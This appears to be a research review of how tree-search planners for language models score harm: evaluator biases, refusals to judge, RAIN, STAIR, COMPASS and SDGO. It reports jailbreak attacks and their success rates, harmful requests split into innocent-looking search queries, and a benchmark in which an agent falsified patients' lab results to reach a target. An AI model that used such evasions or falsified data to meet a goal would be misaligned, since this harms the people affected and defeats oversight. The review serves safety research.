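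Xie and colleagues' score has the same form, written as a product with equal weight on the two terms. In the original example, it gives the harmful step about 0.13 and the harmless step about 0.55. The proposer's low probability for the harmful step counts twice, because the program draws candidates from the model's own probabilities and then uses those probabilities again in the score. But the program also draws at random which candidates to keep, which weakens the effect by an amount that depends on a temperature setting. If it had to keep one of these two steps at a temperature of 0.5, it would still keep the harmful one about 30% of the time. At 0.1, it would do so less than 2% of the time.

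Length can also distort the comparison. A step's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long steps score low unless the program corrects for length. A ten-token command whose tokens average 0.6 has a probability of about 0.006. A forty-token step that first makes a backup and asks the user to confirm, with tokens averaging 0.8, has a probability of about 0.0001. The likelihood term would favor the short command, even though the model gives the careful step's tokens a higher average probability.

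The 0.02 in the example is invented. Yao and colleagues, Hao and colleagues and Xie and colleagues did not measure a real value, because their tasks offered nothing harmful to propose. The format of the prompt probably matters a good deal, just as the markers that close the user's turn affected refusals in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The likelihood prompt for Blocksworld is a series of solved puzzles followed by an unfinished one, which does not resemble a user asking for help. A model that would decline an action in conversation might still assign it a high probability in that prompt.

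### Whether evaluators mark harm down unasked

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which is about bias in general, calls an evaluation distracted if the rating changes when someone adds a feature that is irrelevant to the stated criterion. This means R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p), where R is the rating, x the prompt, y the response, p the criterion and y_f the same response with the extra feature f. Suppose p is the chance of success and f is a harmful side effect that leaves this chance unchanged. An evaluator that lowers its score because of f is then distracted by definition. The hopeful argument counts on this lower score for protection, but people who build evaluators see it as a defect to remove.

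The tree-search experiments above measured whether the chosen branch solved the task, so they can't show whether safety training affects the score. The nearest evidence comes from language models that judge finished answers. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) used 49,938 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. A classifier sorted the responses into ordinary answers, answers with a disclaimer, ethical refusals ("this may be harmful") and technical refusals ("I lack real-time data").

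Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when users judged them, 31% when GPT-4o did and 27% when Llama did. Part of the gap arises because users declared far more ties. The next table leaves out ties and shows the share of the remaining comparisons that each kind of response won, calculated from the published ratios of wins to losses.

| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
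| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The gap shrinks but remains large when Pasch also controls for the response's length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of response it was compared with. The gap is mostly specific to ethical refusals, which lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. Technical refusals lowered it by 20, 29 and 20 points, respectively. Users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both models penalized technical refusals more.

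This is decent evidence that something like safety training affects a general rating of quality. It is much weaker evidence that this effect would protect a search, because both models still chose the other response more often than the refusal. A tree search using such a judge would usually drop the branch that declined and keep the one that complied. That would be the right choice when the request was harmless, as some of the refused requests presumably were. "Which answer is better?" is also a broader question than "can this step reach the goal?", and it leaves more room for values to affect the rating. A judge given the narrower question could hardly score a refusal highly, since refusing seldom completes the task.

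The study also measured how much credit caution receives, but a search needs a penalty for harm, and a judge can give one without the other. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a prompt in Telugu about running a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission. One model listed the steps and added a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted the answer because of that section. This is a single case, and Pasch's data showed no general bonus for disclaimers, but it shows how a harmful branch could pass by including a warning.

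Pasch couldn't observe how the two models were trained, so the link to safety training is an inference. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compares moral judgments by the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of three small open models, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each model read 80 short stories in which someone knowingly causes a side effect without caring about it. The side effect is good in half of the stories and bad in the other half. The model then rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally the person had caused it.

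The question is about intention, and the person's attitude is the same whether the side effect is good or bad. The pretrained models gave largely similar ratings to good and bad side effects. All three fine-tuned models rated the bad ones as more intentional, as people tend to do. When the researchers copied the pretrained model's internal activity into one critical layer of the fine-tuned model, the difference disappeared. So training after pretraining can make the moral character of an outcome affect a rating of something else. But this training covers much more than safety, and the rating it raised was of intention. These results don't show whether a harmful side effect would lower a rating of success.

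### What fills the gaps in a rating prompt

Judges do go beyond their instructions, though not always toward caution. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of responses with exact results on five criteria, including correctness, completeness and concision. A response won only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response had some advantage, the judge had to declare the case undecided. Six open models without reasoning handled every clear case correctly, but in 1,345 such conflicts they picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

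Some of those picks depended on which response came first. The 577 that stayed the same when the order changed all went to the response that won on more criteria, although the instructions explicitly banned majority voting. This shows that a judge may add a premise of its own when the instructions leave a gap. But the models only counted the criteria they had, and the test contained no safety criterion they could have used, so the result is weak support for the hopeful argument.

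Reasoning seems to make judges follow explicit rules more closely. In a related test by Pan and colleagues, models with reasoning broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But when the rubric didn't specify how to trade off criteria and the judge had to read the responses, GPT-6.1-sol still left its deciding premise unstated in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. A capable evaluator might therefore ignore harm if the prompt defines success precisely, but weigh it if the prompt merely asks for the most promising branch. If this guess is right, a vaguer prompt could be safer.

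Other work shows that unstated influences could account for much of a judge's verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that a judge's own scores on the listed criteria predict between 10% (for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) and 74% (for GPT-4o-mini) of the variation in its overall verdicts. The rest could include moral disapproval, a preference for long answers or noise. In twelve tests of bias, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the typical judge from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, slightly above the older GPT-4o's 8.7.

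Ratings of separate qualities also tend to run together. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges gave similar scores on different criteria even when a response was clearly weaker on some of them, a pattern known in essay marking as a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the effect was stronger in language models than in one group of trained human markers and about as strong as in another, though the results depended on how the researchers calibrated the scores. A halo effect could lower a step's success score because the step is harmful, but it could equally make a harmful step look more acceptable because it is competent.

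Reading the evaluator's explanations wouldn't show which of these is happening. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added labels to responses, giving details such as a date or whether a person or a model had written them. The labels shifted the judges' verdicts, but the written justifications never mentioned them. An engineer who wants to know whether an evaluator gives harmful steps lower scores would have to compare its scores for pairs of steps that are equally likely to succeed but differ in harm.

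### When the evaluator refuses to give a score

Safety-trained models sometimes decline to handle sensitive text even when the task is legitimate. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected responses to 100 sensitive statements, some of them hateful or violent, and wanted language models to judge which responses were more heavily moderated. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt, citing safety, so GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the responses instead. The block may have come from a filter that Google runs around the model, in which case it would be weak evidence about the model's own training.

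Refusals to judge look very rare on everyday material. Pasch's statistical analysis includes a GPT-4o verdict for all but 38 of the 49,938 pairs. Even if all 38 missing verdicts were refusals to judge, and all 38 pairs contained an ethical refusal, they would be less than 3% of the pairs containing one. Llama 3 70B had no missing verdicts.

Refusal rates are higher when a model has to rewrite sensitive text. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found refusals in 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates from 2.7% to 32.5% for making hate speech inoffensive, depending on the model and dataset. Mixtral had the lowest rate on one dataset, at 3.7%, and the highest on another, where the posts named many more social groups. Refusals may therefore reflect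 alarming vocabulary as much as actual harm. An evaluator only has to produce a label or a number, so it may refuse less often than these models did.

A refusal's effect on the search depends on how the program handles it. In the Game of 24 example, "sure" was worth 20 points and "impossible" nothing. If an unreadable answer also counted for nothing, a refused step would rank at the bottom. If the program instead averaged only the labels it could read, a step with two refusals and one "sure" would get a perfect score. A program that pruned a branch only when the evaluator answered "impossible" would keep the refused step. If an unreadable answer got a default score in the middle of the scale, the refused step would rank above any harmless step that the evaluator rated unpromising.

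With a voting prompt, a refusal removes a vote but doesn't count against the harmful candidate in particular. The winner is decided by the votes from the times the model did choose. If it refuses every time, all the candidates tie at zero and the program's tie-breaking rule determines the winner.

Schemes that read a probability always produce a score. If the model is more likely to begin its answer with an apology than with "Yes" or "No", the probability of "Yes" falls and the step gets a low score without any special handling. This advantage disappears if the program compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". A weakness of the agreement reward in Reasoning via Planning is that it could give refusals the highest possible confidence. This would happen if the model refused a harmful question in the same words every time and the program treated those words as an answer.

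Engineers usually treat an unusable rating as a technical fault and try to eliminate it. Lipphardt and colleagues had their program retry up to five times when GPT-4o gave an invalid answer. That is sensible for a formatting error, but retrying can also produce a score from an evaluator that sometimes refuses. An evaluator that refused half the time, independently on each attempt, would fail to give a score only about 1.6% of the time after five retries.

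A stricter remedy is to force the model's output into a fixed format. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends this as standard practice for judges. One judge in its pilot gave readable verdicts only about 76% of the time, because a fault made some answers run on far too long. A fixed format raised the share to at least 99.8% for every judge. If the format allows only "sure", "maybe" and "impossible", an evaluator that would have refused has to pick one of the three. Its reluctance then affects the search only if it picks "impossible" for a step that would work.

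## Searching with a score that asks about harm

A tree search can take harm into account by having the evaluator rate it directly. *RAIN* ("rewindable auto-regressive inference"; Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) does this while the model is answering a user. The model rates its own half-written answers as harmless or harmful and continues from those it rates best. Two later systems use a harm score mainly to create training data. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety reward to Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps, and *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search on agents that look up information.

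| System | Proposer | Source of the harm score | When the score acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIN | A model with frozen weights | The same model | While it answers |
| STAIR, main search | A chat model | The same model | Only in creating training data |
| STAIR, optional later search | The chat model after that training | A reward model made from it | While it answers |
| COMPASS | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2, a different model | Only in creating training data |

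RAIN is the only one of these methods in which the same model both proposes and rates branches during use, so it most closely resembles the schemes in the earlier sections.

### How RAIN searches

The weights are frozen, meaning that nothing trains the model at any point. Each node in the tree is a short run of tokens, often smaller than a thought in Tree of Thoughts. From the text so far, the proposer writes several candidate continuations. The program records three numbers for each: the probability p that the model gave it, a value v based on harm ratings, and a count n of visits. It then moves down the tree by picking the candidate with the highest

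v + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

N is the total number of visits to all the candidates at that point, and c is the weight on exploration, which Li and colleagues set to 2. The formula is a form of PUCT, the rule that Lee and colleagues tried, so the proposer's preferences influence the search alongside the harm ratings.

When the program reaches the end of a path, it shows the model the conversation and prompts it to classify the assistant's response as A, "harmless", or B, "harmful". "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. The program then repeats the question with the labels swapped and averages the two scores. If the model always picks A, its scores of +1 and −1 average to zero. The swap does not correct for a bias towards the word "harmless", whichever letter it is paired with.

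The value of a candidate is the average score of all rated texts that begin with it. In the paper's example, the value of "Robbing is" is the average for "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense". After each rating, the program updates every node on the path, adds new candidates at the end, and rewinds to the point where the current search started. It keeps the records and uses them to guide the next attempt.

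Two refinements make the search more efficient. The program passes part of each score to sibling candidates with a similar meaning, as measured by a small separate model. When the existing candidates are alike and all score badly, it also has the proposer generate another. This partly solves the problem Lee and colleagues found, that four proposals often contained only about two ideas.

The search stops when the most-visited candidate has a high enough value or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. In either case, the program permanently adds the most-visited candidate to the answer and starts a new search from there. Choosing by visits rather than value prevents a single lucky rating from deciding the choice, because a candidate collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well. But the required value only determines whether the search stops early, so if the rounds run out, the program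 adds the most-visited candidate even if the evaluator rated every option harmful.

The first ratings can strongly affect which branch the program explores, as an invented example shows. A user asks for help with a burglary, and the proposer gives a probability of 0.5 to an opening that complies and 0.05 to one that declines. The program tries the complying opening first. If the evaluator rates it −1, its total falls to −1 + 2 × 0.5 × 1/2 = −0.5, while the untried opening has 0 + 2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.1. The program then switches to the refusal, even though the proposer gave it one-tenth the probability of the complying opening.

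If the evaluator wrongly rates the complying opening +1 every time, that opening's total is 1.5 after the first visit. The search then doesn't try the refusal for about 120 rounds, and it would probably have stopped by then.

### How well the harm score worked

Li and colleagues tested RAIN on sensitive questions from HH, a dataset that Anthropic built for training helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 judged whether the final answers were harmless. For comparison, each model also wrote 500 separate answers and picked the one it preferred. The last column gives the accuracy of the model's own harm ratings, measured against GPT-4's verdicts.

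| Model | One ordinary answer | Own pick from 500 | RAIN | Self-rating accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

The second and third rows are useful to compare because the two models started with almost the same rate of harmful answers. The search removed under a third of LLaMA-2 7B's harmful answers using ratings barely more accurate than chance, and more than four fifths of LLaMA 30B's using ratings that were 81% accurate. The larger model may also have proposed better alternatives, so rating accuracy may not entirely explain the difference.

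The gains at 7B are small enough that chance could explain part of them. The percentages in the first three columns of results all fit a sample of 202 questions. If that was the sample, LLaMA 7B gave ten more harmless answers with the search than without it. There is also reason to expect some real gain, because the program averages many ratings. If their errors are independent, the average can be more accurate than a single rating, even when each rating is only slightly better than a guess.

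Self-rating accuracy rose unevenly with model size, from 60% for LLaMA 13B to 84% for LLaMA 65B, and from 61% for LLaMA-2 13B to 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. But accuracy doesn't fully predict the benefit. In a separate comparison, LLaMA-2 13B went from 91.1% harmless answers to 98.3%, a proportional cut in harm about as large as LLaMA 30B's, despite its 61% accuracy.

That comparison also served to check GPT-4's judgments. Ten people who were not authors of the paper read the LLaMA-2 13B answers in shuffled order and rated 89.5% of the ordinary answers and 96.6% of the RAIN answers as harmless. They were slightly stricter than GPT-4 but found nearly the same gain.

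RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation on the larger models, from 3.78 times for LLaMA-2 70B to 4.36 times for LLaMA 30B. Generating 500 answers and choosing among them by score took 500 times as long as ordinary generation and worked less well than RAIN. Li and colleagues suggest that random sampling covers too little of the range of possible texts. The coarse score may be another reason, since many of the 500 answers will tie for the top score when the only options are "harmless" and "harmful".

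The larger models lost no helpfulness, while the smaller ones lost a little. On GPT-neo, an older family with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, the search did not make the answers safer. On LLaMA 30B, it did about as well as standard safety training based on either human preferences or feedback from a model.

### What a model without safety training can show

The LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models in these tests were pretrained versions without safety training, so their knowledge of harm came from the text they had learned to predict. RAIN's main result therefore shows that this knowledge can steer a search when the model is prompted to use it, not that safety training carries over into ratings.

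The result also makes later evidence harder to interpret. If a safety-trained model rates harm well in a tree search, pretraining alone might explain it. To find out what safety training adds, an experimenter would have to compare the same model before and after it, with the same search and rating prompt. Li and colleagues used both the pretrained and the chat version of LLaMA-2 13B, but report self-rating accuracy only for the pretrained one.

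RAIN's evaluator also rates text only for harm, so the experiments don't show how the same models would rate harmful text if they were prompted to judge only success.

### The smaller evidence from chat-tuned models

Li and colleagues also tried RAIN on Vicuna, a family of LLaMA models fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna probably learned to refuse some requests from those conversations. It already did so well on HH that Li and colleagues tested it under attack instead. The attack, called GCG, adds a nearly nonsensical string to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model complies. When the attacker could tailor the string to each model, RAIN cut the attack's success rate from 86% to 72% for the 7B model, from 83% to 38% for the 13B model and from 94% to 19% for the 33B model.

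The attack was designed to make the proposer comply, but the evaluator often still rated the result as harmful. This suggests that a chat model can produce a harmful response and still judge it to be harmful. The paper makes no claim about attacks designed with RAIN in mind, which could also target the evaluator.

Against LLaMA-2-chat 13B, the same kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time with the full method and 27% with three of its refinements removed. On a test of common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 68.5% to 72.8%. The rating prompt for that test was about truth rather than harm, so the result is only indirectly relevant.

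An independent test was less encouraging. In *DIESEL*, Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) tested RAIN on three chat models under four kinds of attack, to compare it with their own method. Each cell below gives the attack's success rate without RAIN, then with it.

| Chat model | Adaptive | AutoDAN | DeepInception | GCG | Running time with RAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% → 92% | 61% → 25% | 5% → 3% | 7% → 4% | 20 times |
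| Mistral 7B | 88% → 78% | 93% → 75% | 44% → 38% | 65% → 44% | 9 times |
| Vicuna 7B | 91% → 88% | 69% → 36% | 54% → 33% | 90% → 76% | 23 times |

RAIN helped in every case, by 1 to 36 percentage points. The improvement for Vicuna 7B under GCG was 14 points, the same as in the original paper. The "adaptive" attack, which adjusts its prompt to the model, succeeded against RAIN almost every time on two of the three models. One possible reason is that the evaluator reads the conversation, including the attacker's instructions, which may influence its judgment as well as the proposer's answer.

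The search was also much slower than before. Ganon and colleagues suspect this is because chat models write longer answers, and each extra stretch of text needs its own search.

### STAIR: self-ratings as training data

Zhang and colleagues started with two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, that had some safety training but were easy to trick. They first fine-tuned each model on step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4o, so that the model would analyze a request before answering. Each model then explored different chains of reasoning with Monte Carlo tree search, where each node was one reasoning step and every simulation ran to a final answer.

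The same model rated each final answer, given the user's request. It classed the answer as safe or unsafe and scored its helpfulness from 1 to 5. The program converted both ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, written S for safety and H for helpfulness, and combined them as

R = S × H + 2S

This gives four extreme cases:

| Final answer | S | H | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and very helpful | 1 | 1 | 3 |
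| Safe and unhelpful | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unsafe and unhelpful | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unsafe and very helpful | −1 | 1 | −3 |

The formula follows from what the designers wanted. Helpfulness should raise the reward of a safe answer and lower that of an unsafe one, because detailed help with a crime is worse than vague help. So the effect of H has to depend on S through some function F(S) that is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones. They also wanted the reward to track either rating one for one when the other stays at some fixed level. These conditions lead to

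R = F(S) × H + S − C × F(S) + constant

where C is the helpfulness level at which the reward tracks safety exactly. Setting F(S) = S, C = −1 and the constant to zero gives the formula above. It also guarantees that every safe answer beats every unsafe one.

The guarantee applies only to finished answers. The program passes rewards back up the tree, and if it averages them, as is standard, an intermediate step can score well despite leading to some unsafe answers. Suppose one step always leads to a curt refusal worth 1, and another leads either to a safe and very helpful answer worth 3 or to an unsafe one worth −3. The second step has the higher average if it leads to the safe answer more than two thirds of the time.

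The rating also doesn't cover the reasoning, so a chain with a harmful step and a harmless final answer could get the top score. This matters more for an agent that acts on each step than for a chatbot.

After the search, the program paired better and worse steps that followed the same earlier reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used these pairs for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely. They repeated the search and training three times. Their main test was StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, which they disguised with two jailbreak methods. Higher scores mean safer answers.

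| Stage | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| After training on GPT-4o's reasoning | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| After one round of search and training | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| After two rounds | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| After three rounds | 0.88 | 0.85 |

About half of Llama's improvement, and three quarters of Qwen's, came before the model had rated anything. Some of the later gain may also come from the jailbreak prompts added to the training set in the second and third rounds. The clearest evidence for scoring individual steps comes from the first round on Llama, where training on pairs of steps gave 0.70 and training on pairs of complete answers from the same trees gave 0.67.

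The final stage added search at inference time. Zhang and colleagues replaced the last layer of the trained Llama model and trained the resulting reward model to predict which partial chains had done better in the earlier trees. Beam search with this reward model raised the StrongReject score from 0.88 to 0.94. The reward model is based on self-evaluation, since it learned from the chat model's own ratings, but it is a separate scorer with its own training.

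STAIR shows that a chat model's harm ratings can be good enough to train on. Like RAIN, it explicitly prompts the model to rate safety and does not compare it with a model that never had safety training.

### COMPASS: searching for the harmful branches

Shen and colleagues studied agents that answer questions by writing search queries, extracting evidence from the results and writing a reply. Giving a model these abilities made it less safe. Across three sets of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 45.9% of the time on its own and 52.1% of the time as a search agent. One reason is that the agent can split a harmful request into queries that look innocent.

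COMPASS rewards branches of a tree search for leading to harm, the reverse of the usual aim. Qwen2.5-7B proposes each action, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores it by how well it disguises the harmful intent and how likely it is to end in a harmful answer. DeepSeek also scores the final answers. When the search finds a successful attack, the program locates the first step that exceeded a risk threshold. Qwen then rewrites that step and some later ones to be safer, and the pairs of safe and unsafe steps become training data.

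The scorer and the proposer are different models, so COMPASS provides little evidence about self-evaluation. It relies on Qwen's own judgment only when Qwen rewrites a step, and the prompt for the rewrite already describes that step as unsafe. The trained agent runs without tree search or a harm score.

Training cut Qwen's average rate of harmful answers from 52.1% to 18.0%. Training on the same data cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 27.3% to 14.6%. GPT-4o-mini judged these answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the Qwen agents instead, both rates were higher, but the fall was about as large, from 61.4% to 27.8%.

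Much of this reduction came from the rewriting and training rather than the guided search. Qwen's rate still fell to 28.1% when Shen and colleagues collected the attacks by unguided sampling, and to 21.3% when they used ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, without scores for intermediate steps. Adding the step scores lowered the rate by about three more points and cut the computing time needed to create the data by a third.

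### Why harm is hard to see in a partial branch

An evaluator in a tree search usually has to rate unfinished work. In one example from Shen and colleagues, a user asks which over-the-counter medicines can get them high. The agent first looks up which active ingredients people misuse and then asks which brands contain one of them. The second query could easily come from a worried parent. Even when every query in a run looked safe, the agents in the study sometimes combined the results into harmful answers.

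Even an evaluator that reads the whole branch has to predict what the proposer will do next. A list of a building's entrances could lead to a plan for fire safety or a plan for a burglary, and the right score depends on which is more likely.

RAIN makes this prediction by sampling. The value of a partial answer is the average rating of the continuations tried so far, so the search can detect when an innocent-looking opening tends to lead to harmful text. Sampling can easily miss rare harm. If one continuation in ten is harmful, three samples will all be harmless 73% of the time, and ten samples will all be harmless 35% of the time. Many of the rated texts are also unfinished, so the average may include ratings of incomplete answers.

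A search can also commit to text too early. RAIN can rewind within the current search but can't remove text it has already added to the answer. Ganon and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own method, where a word that seemed harmless when the program chose it may become unsafe in combination with a later one.

Asking a model to forecast the harm directly avoids the sampling, but forecasts are uncertain too. Shen and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-Max, rescore 208 intermediate steps that DeepSeek had scored. The two models agreed on whether a step was high-risk 74.5% of the time. That is only slightly more than the 72% agreement a scorer would get by calling every step low-risk, since DeepSeek had rated only 58 of the steps high-risk. Still, Qwen3-Max also rated nearly three quarters of those 58 steps high-risk. Five human researchers agreed with DeepSeek on 85.4% of a set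 of 48 steps.

These scorers also had an advantage over ordinary evaluators, because they were told that the original request was malicious and instructed to look for disguised harm.

Research on filters that check a chatbot's text as it is generated points to the same difficulty. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a classifier trained on complete responses was clearly less accurate on partial ones. One trained specifically for partial text caught more than 80% of harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a filter to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are, which is close to what a tree search needs. *AERIC* (2026) studies harm that depends on context and never becomes explicit in the wording. It reports that existing filters usually work best on finished or openly harmful text. Harm is probably easier to detect early in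 a single reply than in a plan spread over several ordinary-looking steps.

How a program adds up scores can make small harms count. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each answer a fixed safety budget and subtract a penalty for every unsafe step, which later good steps can't restore. This still depends on the scorer penalizing individual steps, because the total penalty stays at zero if every step looks completely harmless on its own.

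Rating many fragments also takes a lot of computation. *Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that forced Llama 3 8B to begin its answers as if it had agreed to help, and used a separate safety model to score the text that followed. With roughly the same amount of computation, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time when the program chose among complete samples, 70% with beam search and 80% with Monte Carlo tree search. Qiu and colleagues blame the repeated calls to the safety model, which used computation that could have produced more samples. In the RAIN experiments, tree search had beaten 500 complete samples with a fraction of the computation, so its advantage seems to depend on the scorer and the kind of request.

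## Whether a model judges harm as it acts

A harm score makes a search safer only when the evaluator flags a step that the proposer wrote. If one model fills both roles, it has to be stricter when rating steps than when proposing them. Coupling is the degree to which the values shown in a model's proposals match those shown in its ratings. Some coupling is necessary, but with too much, the evaluator won't flag any harmful steps that the model proposes.

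### When a second opinion helps

| | Sound rating | Unsound rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe proposal** | The step competes on its merits | The search may drop a harmless step |
| **Unsafe proposal** | The search can drop the step | False pass |

The evaluator improves safety only when the proposer suggests an unsafe step and the evaluator gives it a low rating. The evaluator needs safety training to do this, because without that training it would accept most unsafe steps. But it must also not fail in the same situations as the proposer.

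Suppose the proposer writes an unsafe step in a share *a* of situations, and the evaluator would accept an unsafe step in a share *b*. The share of situations that end in a false pass is

a × b + φ × √( a(1 − a) × b(1 − b) )

where φ is the correlation between the two kinds of lapse. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The table uses invented numbers, with the proposer writing an unsafe step 10% of the time.

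| Evaluator | b | φ | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.9 | 0 | 9% |
| Safety training, unrelated lapses | 0.1 | 0 | 1% |
| Safety training, partly shared lapses | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Safety training, identical lapses | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |

Without an evaluator, 10% of steps would be unsafe, and an evaluator with the same lapses as the proposer leaves that rate unchanged. It does slightly worse than an evaluator with no safety training, which sometimes rejects an unsafe step. Safety training helps by lowering *b*, but sharing a model with the proposer may raise φ.

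### Recognizing a harmful request and answering it anyway

In *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 500 harmful requests that were disguised to get past safety training. The models included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model responded to the requests and, under a separate prompt, judged whether they were harmful. Most of the models recognized harmful requests more reliably than they declined them. Qwen2.5-72B identified 100% as harmful but declined only 21%.

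Every request in the set was harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would also have scored 100%. The wording of the judging prompt made that verdict slightly more likely, since it asked about any "potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal, or harmful content".

A later test in the same paper, using 480 disguised requests, gives more complete results for two smaller models. The published totals include the two kinds of mismatch and the overall rate of harmful answers, and the other two rows are calculated from these by subtraction.

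| Response to a disguised harmful request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the harm and answered safely | 51% | 13% |
| Recognized the harm and answered harmfully | 21% | 62% |
| Missed the harm and answered safely | 15% | 6% |
| Missed the harm and answered harmfully | 13% | 19% |

Llama recognized the harm in about 62% of the cases where it gave a harmful answer, and Qwen in about 77%. If failing to recognize harm were independent of failing to decline, the two failures would occur together in about 10% of cases for Llama and 20% for Qwen. They actually occur together in 13% and 19%, so their correlation (φ) is about 0.16 for Llama and slightly below zero for Qwen. This is encouraging for same-model self-evaluation, because the two failures were only weakly correlated, if at all, despite coming from the same weights. However, the figures pool several ways of disguising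 a request, and the correlation could differ within each.

The models judged requests here, not partial plans. This difference matters more in a tree search than in a chatbot. If the user's request is harmful, every branch serves the same harmful goal, so recognizing the harm changes the outcome only if the search has a minimum score or a branch that declines. If the request is harmless but one branch is harmful, judging the request does not help the program identify which branch to drop.

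### Training the mismatch away

Ding and colleagues trained a model's behavior using its own judgment. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and some of the requests were harmless. It then judged the request and each answer, and the program turned the two verdicts into a reward.

| Model's verdict on the request | Model's verdict on its answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
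| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

The model also judged whether each answer was appropriate. If it rated a safe answer inappropriate, the program reversed the sign of the reward, so the model couldn't earn points by refusing harmless requests or changing the subject. Training made answers more likely if they scored above the average for their group of eight, and less likely if below. It ran for three rounds of 2,000 examples.

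The share of mismatches fell from 36% to 0% for Llama and from 68% to 1% for Qwen. Harmful answers fell from 34% to 0% for Llama and from 81% to 0% for Qwen. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions rose modestly, from 6% to 10% for Llama and from 2% to 6% for Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet also removed most mismatches, lowering their share to 4% for Llama and 6% for Qwen.

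A further test used 300 requests that were new in their content or their disguise. Before the training, Qwen answered 51% of them harmfully, and it had recognized the harm in more than half of those cases (28% of all requests). After the training, it answered only 3% harmfully, and it recognized the harm in almost none of those cases.

A filter that blocked every request the model recognized as harmful would therefore have removed more than half of the original model's failures but hardly any of the trained model's. With this filter, the original Qwen would have given harmful answers to about 23% of requests, the version fine-tuned on Claude's answers to about 2%, and the version trained on its own judgments to about 3%. A sample of 300 requests is too small to distinguish the last two. The training made the proposer much safer, but it left few failures where an evaluator would disagree with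 the proposer.

Coupling can also let an improvement in one role carry over to the other. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 2,520 examples of judging harmful prompts, with no examples of declining them. The original model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 46%, while the coupled model's fell from 3% to 0%. The coupled model's drop involves only about nine answers, so it is weak evidence on its own.

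### Agents that condemn their own conduct

Most agents that cause harm won't be answering a disguised criminal request. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 office-like tasks in which an honest agent would miss its target. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file were eligible. Minimax-M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as "data entry errors" and overwrote them.

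Each model worked through two versions of every task, one that required it to meet the target and one that only gave it an incentive to do so. A panel of four models scored the finished runs from 0 to 5, where 3 or more meant an intentional violation. The published scores excluded panel members' votes on their own runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had no intentional violations, and the other eleven models had them in 16% to 63% of runs.

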